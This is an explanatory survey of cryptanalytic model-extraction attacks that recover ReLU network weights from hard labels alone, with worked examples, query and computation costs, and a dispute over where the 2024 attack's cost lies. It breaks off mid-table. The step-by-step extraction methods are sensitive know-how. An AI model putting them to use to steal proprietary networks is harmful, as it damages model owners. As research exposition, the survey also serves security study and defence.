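# Extracting the parameters of ReLU neural networks from output labels alone

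## Why was returning only labels thought to protect a network's weights?

Model extraction is an attack on a neural network that its owner keeps secret but lets other people use. The attacker sends inputs to the service and uses the answers to work out the network's parameters, the numbers inside it. Owners want to keep the parameters secret because gathering the training data, searching for a good design and running the training all cost money, and because an attacker who holds a copy can study it in private to find inputs that fool the original.

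From 2019 on, several groups recovered the parameters of small networks to many decimal places, but they relied on services that return detailed numerical output. A service can easily return only the name of the winning class, such as "dog" or "car", and some of the same researchers listed this among the measures that would stop their attacks. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Chen, Dong and colleagues then published the first attack that recovers a ReLU network's parameters from these labels alone.

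### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A ReLU neuron (the name is short for rectified linear unit) multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. In a fully connected network the neurons stand in layers, and each one receives the outputs of every neuron in the layer before. The final layer computes weighted sums without the cut at zero. With one hidden layer, the whole network is

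f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. Deeper networks repeat the inner step.

Researchers describe the size of such a network by listing its layer widths from input to output, as d0-d1-...-1. A 784-128-1 network has 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs are typically the pixels of a 28-by-28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The hidden layer has 100,352 weights and 128 biases.

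A tiny network shows what kind of function this is. Take one input, two hidden neurons and

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 2) − 1.

Below x = 0, both neurons are inactive and the output is −1. Between 0 and 2, only the first is active and the output is x − 1. Above 2, both are active and the output is 3 − x. The graph therefore has three straight pieces, with corners at x = 0 and x = 2, where the neurons switch. These two inputs are the critical points.

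With two inputs, the critical points of a first-layer neuron form a straight line across the plane, and the lines of all the neurons together cut the plane into regions. Within a region, the activation pattern (which neurons are active and which are inactive) does not change. Each neuron there either always passes its sum on or always contributes nothing, so the entire network, however deep, computes a single linear formula. With 784 inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of 783 dimensions that divide the input space in the same way. Neurons in later layers also have surfaces where they switch on or off, but these bend where they cross the surfaces of earlier neurons. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that for almost all networks (under a mild assumption about the regions) the bends occur at all such crossings and nowhere else. An observer who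 could see the surfaces could therefore tell which layer each neuron is in.

### What an attacker can hope to recover

No attacker can recover the exact weights from answers alone, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function. Neither does doubling all the incoming weights and the bias of one neuron and halving every weight that the next layer applies to its output. Any positive factor c works in place of two, since ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) when c is positive. A negative factor doesn't work, because it swaps the inputs for which the neuron is active with those for which it outputs zero.

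The realistic goal is functional equivalence, meaning a copy that computes the same function as the victim network. An attacker who sees only labels cannot quite achieve this, because multiplying the final output by a positive constant changes no label. Chen and colleagues therefore accept a copy that equals the victim's function up to such a constant. Computers also round their numbers, so in practice researchers report how far the two outputs can differ and on what share of inputs.

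Even this goal is impractical for some networks. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, constructed networks whose output is nonzero only on a tiny fraction of the inputs. An attacker has to find one of those inputs by chance, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the network's width. Attacks on ReLU networks therefore assume that trained networks are not built like this.

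### Five kinds of answer, and the comparison with ciphers

How much an attacker can learn depends on what the service returns. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five cases, from the least informative to the most:

1. the hard label, which is the name of the winning class and nothing else;
2. the label together with its probability score;
3. the labels and scores of the few highest-ranking classes;
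4. the scores of all classes;
5. the raw output (the logits), meaning the numbers the network computes before anything turns them into probabilities.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that extracting a network's parameters is a cryptographic problem. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker submits any messages they like, sees the ciphertexts and tries to deduce the key. Extraction has the same form, with the input as plaintext, the parameters as key and the raw output as ciphertext. The layers of a network also resemble the rounds of a block cipher, and an attacker can strip them off one at a time. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, while people who train neural networks aim for accuracy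 and do not consider such attacks. Carlini and his co-authors therefore thought it would be very surprising if networks turned out to be safe.

The analogy is limited because a cipher works on exact bits, while a network works on rounded real numbers. A rounding error in one layer distorts what the attacker can observe of the next, and much of the effort in the 2020 attack went into controlling these errors.

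### How raw outputs give the weights away

The attack starts by looking for corners along a line through the space of inputs. The attacker measures the slope of the output at both ends of the line, each time by querying two inputs a tiny step apart. In the one-input example, the slope is 0 at x = −1 and −1 at x = 4, so at least one neuron must switch in between. The attacker then splits the interval and measures again to narrow down the location. Once an interval seems to hold a single corner, the attacker extends the two straight pieces until they meet and queries that point to check that the corner is there.

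An attacker can use each corner to find the weights of one neuron. Suppose a neuron with two inputs computes ReLU(2x − 6y − 2), and the rest of the network multiplies its output by 5. When the neuron is active, it adds 10 to the slope in the x direction and −30 to the slope in the y direction. When it is inactive, it adds nothing. The attacker measures both slopes on each side of the critical point and subtracts. All other neurons are in the same state on both sides, so their contributions cancel. The differences are 10 and −30, or −10 and 30, because the attacker does not yet know which side is active. Either way, the weight on y is −3 times the weight on x. The bias then follows from the position of the critical point, where the weighted sum, including the bias, is zero.

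The attacker has the neuron's signature, its weights up to an unknown multiple. As the rescaling argument showed, the attacker doesn't need the size of the multiple, but does need its sign. Sign recovery, which means finding the side on which the neuron is active, is easy if the attacker can move this neuron's sum while holding the others in its layer still, because only a nudge towards the active side changes the output. The attacker can usually isolate a neuron in this way only when the layers shrink quickly enough from one to the next. In other networks, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron.

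In later layers, the attacker also can't set a neuron's inputs freely, because they are the outputs of earlier layers. On average about half of those earlier neurons are inactive at any given input, and the weights attached to an inactive neuron can't be recovered at that input. The attacker therefore collects several critical points of the same neuron, obtains a partial signature from each and joins the signatures where they overlap.

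The best-known result concerns a 784-128-1 network trained on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues extracted it in under an hour with 2^21.5 queries, about three million. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2^−25, or 3 × 10^−8. They give a worst-case error of about 2^5 for the earlier attack of Jagielski and colleagues on a network of the same shape. That attack needed fewer queries, and its copies still gave the original's label on 99.98% of the test images, which shows how much weaker agreement on labels is than agreement on outputs.

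Two later papers removed most of the remaining limits on the raw-output attack. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023, presented at Eurocrypt 2024), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search for signs with methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The main method changes the input so that the target neuron's sum moves as much as possible compared with the others, then compares how strongly the output reacts on each side of the boundary where the neuron switches on or off. They found the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, where an exhaustive search would have had to cover 2^256 combinations per layer. However, they assumed the signatures were already known, and in deep networks those turned out to be harder to obtain than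 the signs.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, traced the trouble to systems of equations with too little information and to critical points of deeper neurons being mistaken for those of the target layer. After fixing both problems, they ran the whole attack using only queries, building on the layers already extracted to recover each new one. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, credit this work, presented at Eurocrypt 2026, with showing that end-to-end extraction of trained models from raw outputs is feasible. The extracted networks were narrow, with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. Extracting the MNIST network took under two hours and roughly 300 million queries, and the copy's relative error stayed below 0.003% on three quarters of the inputs. On a network twice as wide,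 the attack failed at the seventh layer. All of these networks are far smaller than a large language model, which has billions of parameters and a different design.

### Why labels stop this attack

Every step above depends on measuring slopes, which labels don't provide. In the one-input example, suppose the service returns 1 when f(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. The label is 0 up to x = 1, then 1 until x = 3, then 0 again. It doesn't change at the corners at 0 and 2, so the answers don't reveal them. An attacker who queries two inputs a tiny step apart gets the same label twice nearly everywhere, so the estimated slope is zero.

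The attacker can detect only the label changes at the decision-boundary points, 1 and 3, and no neuron switches at either. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues describe the same situation in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, for a network that tells dogs from cars. On a path from one picture to another, the label stays "dog" as the path crosses one critical point, where a neuron switches, and stays "car" as it crosses the next. The change from "dog" to "car" shows only that the network's two largest final outputs have become equal, which is no direct evidence about any neuron in the middle of the network.

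Labels also carry little information. If each parameter is a 64-bit number, then by Chen and colleagues' way of counting, the parameters of the 784-128-1 network form a key of about 6.4 million bits, after subtracting one free scale per neuron. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit. This count does not rule out extraction, since the raw-output attack already used three million queries on a network of that size and a useful copy does not need all 64 bits of every weight. The obstacle was that nobody knew how to turn label changes into equations for the weights.

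Researchers proposed returning only labels as a defence against their own extraction attacks. Carlini and colleagues listed three promising defences (detecting the attack, adding noise and returning only the label) and wrote that any of them would "easily break" their method. Jagielski and colleagues said much the same of their own attack. In the slides for their 2024 talk, Chen and colleagues report that earlier papers called the label-only setting "a strong defense". That is more than these two groups claimed in the passages above, where they wrote only about their own attacks and did not argue that all others would fail. The slides also cite Rolnick and Körding, who give added noise, rather than returning only labels, as their example of a defence in their conclusion.

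Nobody thought that returning only labels protects a network's behaviour in general, since an attacker can always train a new network on the labels and get something that acts much like the original. But such training does not recover the exact function. Jagielski and colleagues tried it on small pictures of clothing, and even when they used the original network's random seeds, the copies agreed with it on at most 93.7% of test images and about two thirds of random inputs. Hiding the scores seemed to limit attackers to approximate copies like these.

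In the 2024 attack, the attacker no longer sees the raw output, but the other assumptions of the 2020 attack remain. The attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and their widths) and can submit any real numbers as input, including ones that no camera or scanner would produce. The victim network computes in 64-bit arithmetic, uses only ReLU activations, and has a single output, so the label shows only whether f(x) is greater than zero. Chen and colleagues call the single output fundamental to their method, which does not apply to networks with more than one.

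## How does the 2024 attack recover the weights from labels?

Labels reveal the exact value of the network's output f(x) only at the decision boundary, where the label changes between 0 and 1 and f(x) = 0. Chen and colleagues built their attack on this fact. Each boundary point gives the attacker an equation, and enough equations from the right points determine all the weights and biases. Picking the right points is hard because the attacker can't tell from a boundary point which neurons are active there.

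The attack has five steps:

1. Collect many decision-boundary points.
2. At each one, work out the linear formula that the network follows nearby.
3. Pick a few of the points, assume an activation pattern for each, and solve for the weights layer by layer.
4. Solve for all the biases at once.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other choices of points, and discard the wrong candidates.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show every step. Let the victim be

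f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ + 2) + 0.5 · ReLU(4x₁ − 4x₂) − 6.

The attacker knows that the network has the shape 2-2-1. As before, the label is 1 where f is positive and 0 elsewhere.

### Finding the boundary and measuring its direction

The attacker starts at a random input and moves in a random direction until the label changes. Suppose the start is (0, 0), where the label is 0, and the attacker moves along x₂. At (0, 3) the label is 1, so the boundary lies in between. The attacker then runs a binary search, querying the midpoint and keeping the half in which the label changes. The label is 1 at (0, 1.5) and 0 at (0, 0.75), so the boundary lies between these points. A little over 40 halvings locate the boundary point, (0, 1), to within 10⁻¹².

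Near this point, the network follows a single linear formula, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + c. To find it, the attacker steps off the boundary along one coordinate and returns along another. Increasing x₁ by 0.1 gives the label 1, so a₁ must be positive. A second binary search, along x₂, finds the boundary again at (0.1, 0.95). The formula is zero at both boundary points, so 0.1a₁ − 0.05a₂ = 0, and a₂ is twice a₁. Multiplying the formula by a positive number doesn't change the labels, so the attacker can't determine its scale and sets a₁ to 1. Since the formula is zero at (0, 1), c is −2, which gives x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. The true formula in this region is 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, exactly twice as large.

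The pair (1, 2) is called the normal because it points at right angles to the boundary. If the network has more inputs, the attacker repeats the second search for each remaining coordinate. In a network without hidden layers, one formula holds everywhere, so the attack would already be complete.

The example needs two more boundary points:

| Boundary point | Active neurons (hidden from the attacker) | Recovered formula |
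|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | first only | x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| (1, −2) | second only | x₁ − x₂ − 3 |
| (1, 0) | both | x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 |

The steps have to be small enough that no neuron switches. If one switches during the search along some coordinate, the coefficient for that coordinate is wrong, but the others may still be right because the attacker measures each separately. Chen and colleagues therefore treat two formulas that agree on nearly all coefficients as the same formula, and keep the version that appears much more often. Afterwards, the attacker should have about one formula per activation pattern.

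### From formulas to weights and biases

Suppose the attacker correctly assumes that only the first neuron is active at (0, 1), only the second at (1, −2), and both at (1, 0).

When only one hidden neuron is active, the network computes u · (w·x + b) + c, where w and b are the neuron's weights and bias, u is the weight on its output and c is the output bias. The normal to the decision boundary at that point is a multiple of w, so the attacker can get the two neuron signatures, (1, 2) and (1, −1), directly from the normals.

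Whether these multiples are positive depends on the sign of u, which the attacker has to guess. One guess is enough for both neurons because all the output weights in the layer have the same sign. At a boundary point where only one neuron is active, its positive output times u must cancel c, so u has the opposite sign to c, and c is the same for every neuron in the layer.

If the attacker guesses "positive", the hidden weights are (1, 2) and (1, −1). At the third point both neurons contribute, so the output weights have to satisfy

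u₁ · (1, 2) + u₂ · (1, −1) = (1, 0.5).

The solution is u₁ = u₂ = 0.5. That leaves the three biases, and the attacker finds them from the requirement that the copy be zero at all three points:

- at (0, 1): 1 + 0.5b₁ + c = 0
- at (1, −2): 1.5 + 0.5b₂ + c = 0
- at (1, 0): 1 + 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₂ + c = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives b₂ = 0. Then c = −1.5 and b₁ = 1. The extracted network is

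0.5 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) + 0.5 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.5,

which equals f/4 for every input. The factor 4 is the slope of f along x₁ when both neurons are active. Chen and colleagues prove that the same rule holds in general: with exact arithmetic and the right choices, the copy is the victim's function divided by the size of that slope with all neurons active. This is the positive constant that labels can't reveal.

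### Discarding the wrong candidates

A real attacker doesn't know which of the three points has both neurons active. There are three possibilities and two sign guesses for each, so there are six candidates:

| Point assumed to have both neurons active | Guessed sign | Output weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 0.5, 0.5 | equals f/4 |
| (1, 0) | − | −0.5, −0.5 | label is always 0 |
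| (1, −2) | + | −1, 2 | signs contradict the guess |
| (1, −2) | − | 1, −2 | signs contradict the guess |
| (0, 1) | + | −1, 2 | signs contradict the guess |
| (0, 1) | − | 1, −2 | signs contradict the guess |

Chen and colleagues filter candidates with three tests. The first uses the model signature (distinct from a neuron signature), which is the set of all the network's local formulas. The attacker computes the candidate's formula under every possible activation pattern and checks that the formulas measured in step 2 are among them. Because some measurements will be bad, the test requires a match for only 95% of the formulas that appeared more than once. The second test compares the signs in the solved network with the signs the attacker guessed. It was meant to catch wrong guesses, but it also removes many candidates built on wrong activation patterns, since their signs are roughly random.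 The last four rows of the table fail both tests.

The second row passes both. Its hidden weights are (−1, −2) and (−1, 1), its hidden biases are −1 and 0, and its output bias is −1.5. It reproduces all three measured formulas, and its output weights are negative, as guessed. But the signature test doesn't check whether the assumed patterns really occur at the chosen points. In this candidate, the first neuron's sum at (0, 1) is −3, so the neuron is inactive exactly where the attacker assumed it was active. The network computes

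−0.5 · ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) − 0.5 · ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) − 1.5,

which is never above −1.5, so its label is 0 everywhere.

In the third test, the attacker compares each candidate's labels with the victim's on random inputs and keeps the candidate that agrees most often. This needs few or no new queries, because the attacker can reuse inputs from the first two steps. Here, a single input such as (0, 3), which the victim labels 1, is enough to rule out the fake.

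The same thing happens in any network with one hidden layer. A wrong guess reverses the signs of the hidden and output weights but leaves the output bias unchanged, so every term has the same sign and the label never changes. Determining the sign therefore takes very little work in these networks.

### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, the attacker starts at the first and works towards the output. To recover a neuron in layer i, the attacker uses a boundary point where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the layer before is active. At such a point the network reduces to

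f(x) = g · (w · Cx) + constant,

where w holds the neuron's unknown weights, C combines the layers already recovered, and g is a single number that stands for everything between this neuron and the output.

Only one neuron in layer i can be active, because a second would make the normal a mixture of two sets of weights in unknown proportions. Every neuron in the previous layer must also be active, because an inactive one would hide the weight attached to it. The raw-output attack of 2020 could recover missing weights from other points, but this attack has to get all of a neuron's weights from one point.

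Rescaling the normal removes the size of g, so only its sign is unknown. Chen and colleagues show that this sign is the same for every neuron in the layer, as long as the later layers are in the same state at all the points used. This is because, as in the example, each neuron's contribution has to cancel the same constant. The attacker therefore guesses one sign per hidden layer, then finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations, one for each input coordinate.

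For a network with n hidden neurons, the attacker needs n + 1 boundary points: one for each hidden neuron, and one where every neuron in the last hidden layer is active, to recover the output weights. The same points give n + 1 equations, which the attacker solves together at the end to find the n hidden biases and the output bias.

### Which networks the attack can recover

The required points don't always exist. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the attack must find a boundary point where only that neuron is active. Such a point can exist only if the neuron's output weight and the output bias have opposite signs, so all of these output weights must share one sign. The victim in the example meets this condition, with output weights of 1 and 0.5 and an output bias of −6.

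The small network from the previous section, ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 2) − 1, has no boundary point where only the second neuron is active, because that neuron's output weight and the output bias are both negative. The network's boundary points are 1, where only the first neuron is active, and 3, where both are.

This is a severe restriction for networks with one hidden layer. When all the output weights share a sign, the ReLU terms all bend the graph the same way, so one of the two classes must fill a convex region, where the line segment between any two inputs stays inside the region. Many classifiers have no such class. If each sign were independently positive or negative with equal probability, a network with 128 hidden neurons would meet the condition with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The signs in a trained network aren't random in this way, and the ten image classifiers that Chen and colleagues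 trained and extracted must have met the condition, but those had only two hidden neurons each.

A persistent neuron, which is active at every boundary point, causes a similar problem. No other neuron in its layer is ever active alone, so the attack can't recover any of the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they need may not occur, and leave the problem to future work. They set aside neurons that are never active, arguing that owners usually prune these before deploying a network.

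The attack also requires the network to have at least as many inputs as its widest hidden layer has neurons. A neuron in layer i has one unknown weight for each neuron in layer i − 1, and the attacker has only one equation per input coordinate. Chen and colleagues point out that networks in computer vision often meet this requirement because images have many pixels.

With one point per neuron, the attack on a deeper network needs both enough inputs and hidden layers that never get wider towards the output. In a 10-2-3-1 network, for example, the attacker has to separate the contributions of three neurons in the second hidden layer to find the output weights, but those neurons receive only what passes through the two neurons in the first. The ten input coordinates therefore give at most two independent equations for three unknowns. The deeper networks in the 2024 experiments all had two hidden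 layers of two neurons, so the problem didn't arise.

### What the attack costs

Appendix B of the paper gives the number of queries as roughly

d₀ · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε),

where d₀ is the number of inputs, n the number of hidden neurons and ε the precision of the binary search. The logarithm is the length of one search. The factor d₀ is there because the attacker needs d₀ − 1 further boundary points to measure the formula at each point collected. Precision is cheap: going from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ adds about seven queries to each search.

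The factor 2ⁿ comes from the unknown activation patterns. The attacker can't search directly for a point where only a particular neuron is active, so has to collect random boundary points until the right patterns turn up. If each neuron were active at half of these points, independently of the others, any given pattern would appear about once in 2ⁿ points. Chen and colleagues therefore tried 8 · 2ⁿ random starts and directions. With this factor of 8, the formula gives about 2^23.3 queries for a 2048-4-1 network at a precision of 10⁻¹², and they counted 2^23.32.

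The computation grows much faster. After the clean-up, the attacker has up to about 2ⁿ different formulas and must choose n + 1 of them, without knowing which belong to which neurons. There are roughly (2ⁿ)ⁿ⁺¹ ways to choose. For each choice there are 2ᵏ combinations of sign guesses, where k is the number of hidden layers, and each candidate requires solving up to about n systems of equations. The total is about

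n · 2^(n² + n + k).

For four neurons in one hidden layer, this gives 2^23, or about eight million systems, which a laptop could handle. This is much larger than the exact count. Four neurons allow 15 usable patterns, and counting the choices exactly gives 30,030 candidates with two systems each, or about 2^16 systems.

For ten neurons in two hidden layers, the formula gives 2^115 systems to solve. An exact count for two layers of five neurons is lower, about 2^100, but a computer that solved a trillion systems per second would still need more than 50 billion years. For the 784-128-1 network that the raw-output attack copied, the 2024 attack would need around 2^143 queries, which alone makes it infeasible.

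### A disagreement about where the cost lies

Later papers say that the 2024 attack takes exponential time, but they give different reasons. Carlini and colleagues, who published a faster attack in 2025, write that the 2024 attack needs "a polynomial number of queries but an exponential execution time". They call sign recovery its "main bottleneck" and say that the attack tries every combination of signs for a layer's neurons. They therefore estimate that it would have taken 2^256 time on their own network, whose widest layers have 256 neurons.

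This doesn't match Appendix B, which is the same in the ePrint version of the paper. The number of queries grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but it doubles with every additional neuron, so it isn't polynomial in the size of the network. The attack also guesses one sign per layer, not one per neuron, which gives four combinations for ten neurons in two layers. Guessing all ten signs separately would still give only 1,024. Chen and colleagues call the search through combinations of boundary points "the bottleneck of the total computation complexity".

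The 2^256 estimate is therefore much too low. Carlini and colleagues' network has 832 hidden neurons in four layers, and the formula in Appendix B gives about 2^693,070 for a network of that shape. The 2024 attack doesn't apply to that network anyway, because the attack handles only two classes and the network has ten outputs. Carlini and colleagues do mention this limit, and they add that signature recovery is polynomial only for certain architectures. Their account of the signs would fit the raw-output attack of 2020 better.

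Ito, Miura and Todo's 2026 paper on sign recovery also attributes the attack's exponential running time to the signs. Their 2025 paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, said only that the method applies to limited models and takes exponential time. Xiaoyang Dong, who co-wrote the 2024 attack paper, has since co-written two papers that mention the attack. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) both call it exponential without attributing this to the signs.

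A better method of recovering signs would not be enough to extend the attack to larger networks. By the count in Appendix B, knowing every sign in advance would save a factor of only 2ᵏ, which is four for a network with two hidden layers. The attacker would still have to wait for rare activation patterns and then guess which point belongs to which neuron. The 2025 attack avoids both problems by looking for dual points, where the boundary bends because a neuron switches on or off.

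## How large a network can be extracted from labels alone?

The 2024 attack worked on networks with up to four neurons. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first full extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone, on networks with 64 or 96 hidden neurons. Other researchers have run parts of the attack on a network with 832 hidden neurons and nearly a million parameters, but they had to read some of the network's internals.

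### Why the number of parameters is misleading

Chen and colleagues tested the 2024 attack on networks with random weights and on image classifiers that they trained themselves. These are some of the results at the finest search precision they used for each network:

| Network | Weights | Parameters | Hidden neurons | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-2-1 | trained on MNIST | 1,573 | 2 | 1.3 million |
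| 3072-2-1 | trained on CIFAR-10 | 6,149 | 2 | 5 million |
| 1024-2-2-1 | random | 2,059 | 4 | 6 million |
| 2048-4-1 | random | 8,201 | 4 | 12 million |
| 50240-2-1 | random | 100,485 | 2 | 83 million |
| 25120-4-1 | random | 100,489 | 4 | 107 million |

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each trained network distinguished only two classes, such as the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST or frogs and horses in CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifiers were right on 85% to 95% of test images and the CIFAR-10 classifiers on 69% to 84%. Every attack finished within several hours on a single processor core. At the finer precision, the error bound on the output of each copied classifier was at most 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002.

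Extracting the largest network took 2^26.67 queries. It has about as many parameters as the 784-128-1 network from the raw-output attack, but nearly all of them are weights between 25,120 inputs and just four neurons. The number of queries grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but doubles with each extra neuron. The query formula overestimates the count for this network by a factor of about 1.6, although it matched the count for the 2048-4-1 network almost exactly.

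### Following the boundary to a bend

The attack that Carlini and colleagues presented at Eurocrypt 2025 starts by collecting dual points, which are points on the decision boundary where a neuron switches on or off. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, so a bend indicates a dual point.

To find a bend, the attacker locates two nearby boundary points by binary search and extends the line through them. The line stays on the boundary until the boundary bends, at what is called a dual point. The attacker then finds the boundary again beyond the bend and measures its normal on both sides of the bend, coordinate by coordinate, much as in the 2024 attack. This works with any number of classes, because the attacker can follow the boundary between any two of them.

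It usually takes two bends to determine a neuron's weights, at least in the first layer. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface made of flat pieces, and each bend is a straight line where two pieces meet. All points on the bend are dual points of the same neuron, so the bend lies in the plane where that neuron switches. Suppose the normals on the two sides of a bend are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The bend is at right angles to both, so it runs in the direction (−1, 1, 1). The neuron's plane contains this line, but its tilt around the line is still unknown.

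Suppose the attacker finds another fold of the same neuron, with normals (0, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0). It runs in the direction (−3, 1, −1). The plane that contains both folds has the normal (1, 2, −1), up to a multiple, and this normal is the neuron's signature. The bias follows from the plane's position.

The attacker doesn't know which folds belong to the same neuron, but can test them in pairs. With three inputs, the folds are lines, and two folds of the same first-layer neuron lie in a common plane, while two unrelated lines almost never do. With more inputs, the attacker calculates how many independent directions the two folds span together.

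For a deeper layer, the attacker first passes the dual points and the directions of the folds through the layers already recovered. In the output space of those layers, the target neuron's switching surface is flat again. As in the raw-output attack, inactive neurons in the previous layer hide some of the weights, so the attacker must combine more than two dual points.

To find the sign, the attacker starts at a dual point and walks along the boundary on both sides of the neuron's switching surface. Each walk ends when a neuron in a later layer switches and causes another bend. The target neuron's output changes during the walk on the active side but stays at zero on the inactive side. This change also alters the sums of the later neurons, so the next bend tends to come sooner on the active side.

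Carlini and colleagues give a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a step changes the target neuron's sum by ε and each other neuron's sum in its layer by about ε/√d, where d is the width of the layer. The changes in the other neurons form a vector of length about ε. On the active side, the target neuron adds a change of ε at right angles to this vector, so the total length is about √2 · ε, or 1.4 times the length without it. In their experiments, the later neurons changed about 1.2 times as fast on the active side.

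A single comparison is often wrong, so the attacker repeats it at many dual points and takes a majority vote. If a share ½ + δ of the votes is correct, about ln(1/α)/(2δ²) votes are enough to keep the chance of a wrong result below α. For a 1% chance of error, the attacker needs about 100 votes if 65% of them are correct, but about 1,000 if only 55% are.

### The network with 832 neurons

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a 3072-256-256-256-64-10 network that they trained on CIFAR-10. The network has 935,370 parameters and classifies 52% of test images correctly, which is normal for a fully connected network on this task. They recovered the signatures in about 16 hours on a 256-core computer with a graphics processor, usually to 18 or more bits of precision. Finding the signs took about 8.5 hours, and all 832 were correct, though 13 neurons needed a second run.

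This was not an attack that an outsider could have carried out, because the researchers took several shortcuts:

- They computed the boundary's normals from the network's own parameters, which replaced most of the searching.
- They left out the time needed to match dual points to neurons. Some neurons in the later layers were so rarely active that the attack needed up to a million dual points, and they expected that comparing all pairs would take weeks.
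- They attacked each layer as if they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly.
- For the sign tests, they started from a supply of known critical points for each neuron.

The experiment is good evidence that each step can work at this size, but it doesn't show that the steps work together when the attacker has only labels and every error carries over to the next layer. Carlini and colleagues left a complete black-box attack on such a network to future work.

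They later added a complete black-box demonstration to the online version of the paper. Ito and colleagues caution that its target is an artificial model with untrained weights and a special structure that makes the signs easier to recover.

### Neurons that almost never switch

The 2025 attack can recover a neuron only if the attacker finds inputs where it switches. Ito and colleagues (2025) argued that finding such inputs becomes unrealistic in deep networks because of persistent neurons, including those that switch off only on very rare inputs. If a neuron is inactive on only one input in a billion, an attacker who tries a million inputs will probably never see it switch.

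They trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. In each layer, they looked at the neuron least often active and the one least often inactive. The probability that the first was active and the probability that the second was inactive both fell exponentially with depth.

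They also collected a million dual points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. If a neuron is active with probability p, the chance that it is active on exactly one of two random inputs is 2p(1 − p). In the tenth layer, the number of dual points found for a neuron was roughly proportional to this chance. The number of queries needed to find the rarest switches between active and inactive therefore grows exponentially with depth.

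An attacker can ignore neurons that are never active, because they contribute nothing to the output. Ignoring a persistent neuron is a serious problem, because its output feeds into every neuron of the next layer. Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and then tried to recover the weights in the tenth. The error fell at first as they used more dual points, but soon levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width.

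This is a strong objection to the claim that the 2025 attack always takes polynomial time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the decision boundary, but they thought this unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito and colleagues found the problem in normally trained networks, though these were much deeper than the 832-neuron network. They also tested only one basic design, so it isn't clear how common such neurons are in the networks that companies deploy.

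They also proposed a remedy called cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron never outputs zero, so it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Suppose a persistent neuron computes ReLU(x − y + 10), where x and y are outputs of the previous layer and x − y practically never falls below −10. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies this output by 3, its sum contains 3x − 3y + 30. The attacker can use dual points of this next neuron and include x and y among the unknown terms. The coefficients 3 and −3 then give the persistent neuron's signature, while the constant becomes part of the next neuron's bias.

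If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights. This is enough, because the copy can use those mixtures as neurons without a ReLU and adjust the next layer to match. The copy will be right except possibly on the very rare inputs where a persistent neuron switches off.

In tests on MNIST networks, the method recovered the mixtures for 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer of networks 64, 128 and 256 neurons wide. The recovered directions were within an angle of about 10⁻⁸ of the true ones. However, matching becomes harder because the attacker has to compare three or four dual points at a time to be confident that they belong to the same neuron.

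### The first full extraction of trained deep networks

Walking along the boundary to find the signs is hard with queries alone. The measured normals contain small errors, so an attacker can mistake an error for a bend. Long steps may miss a bend, and short steps use many queries. In 2026, Ito and colleagues replaced the walk with the cosine method, which uses the normals the attacker has already measured at the dual points and usually needs no further queries.

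When the target neuron is active, the boundary's normal includes a multiple of the neuron's weights. When it is inactive, this part is missing. In the example with three inputs, the signature is (1, 2, −1). The attacker computes the cosine of the angle between the signature and each normal, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they are parallel:

| Fold | Normal on the inactive side | Cosine | Normal on the active side | Cosine |
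|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.87 |
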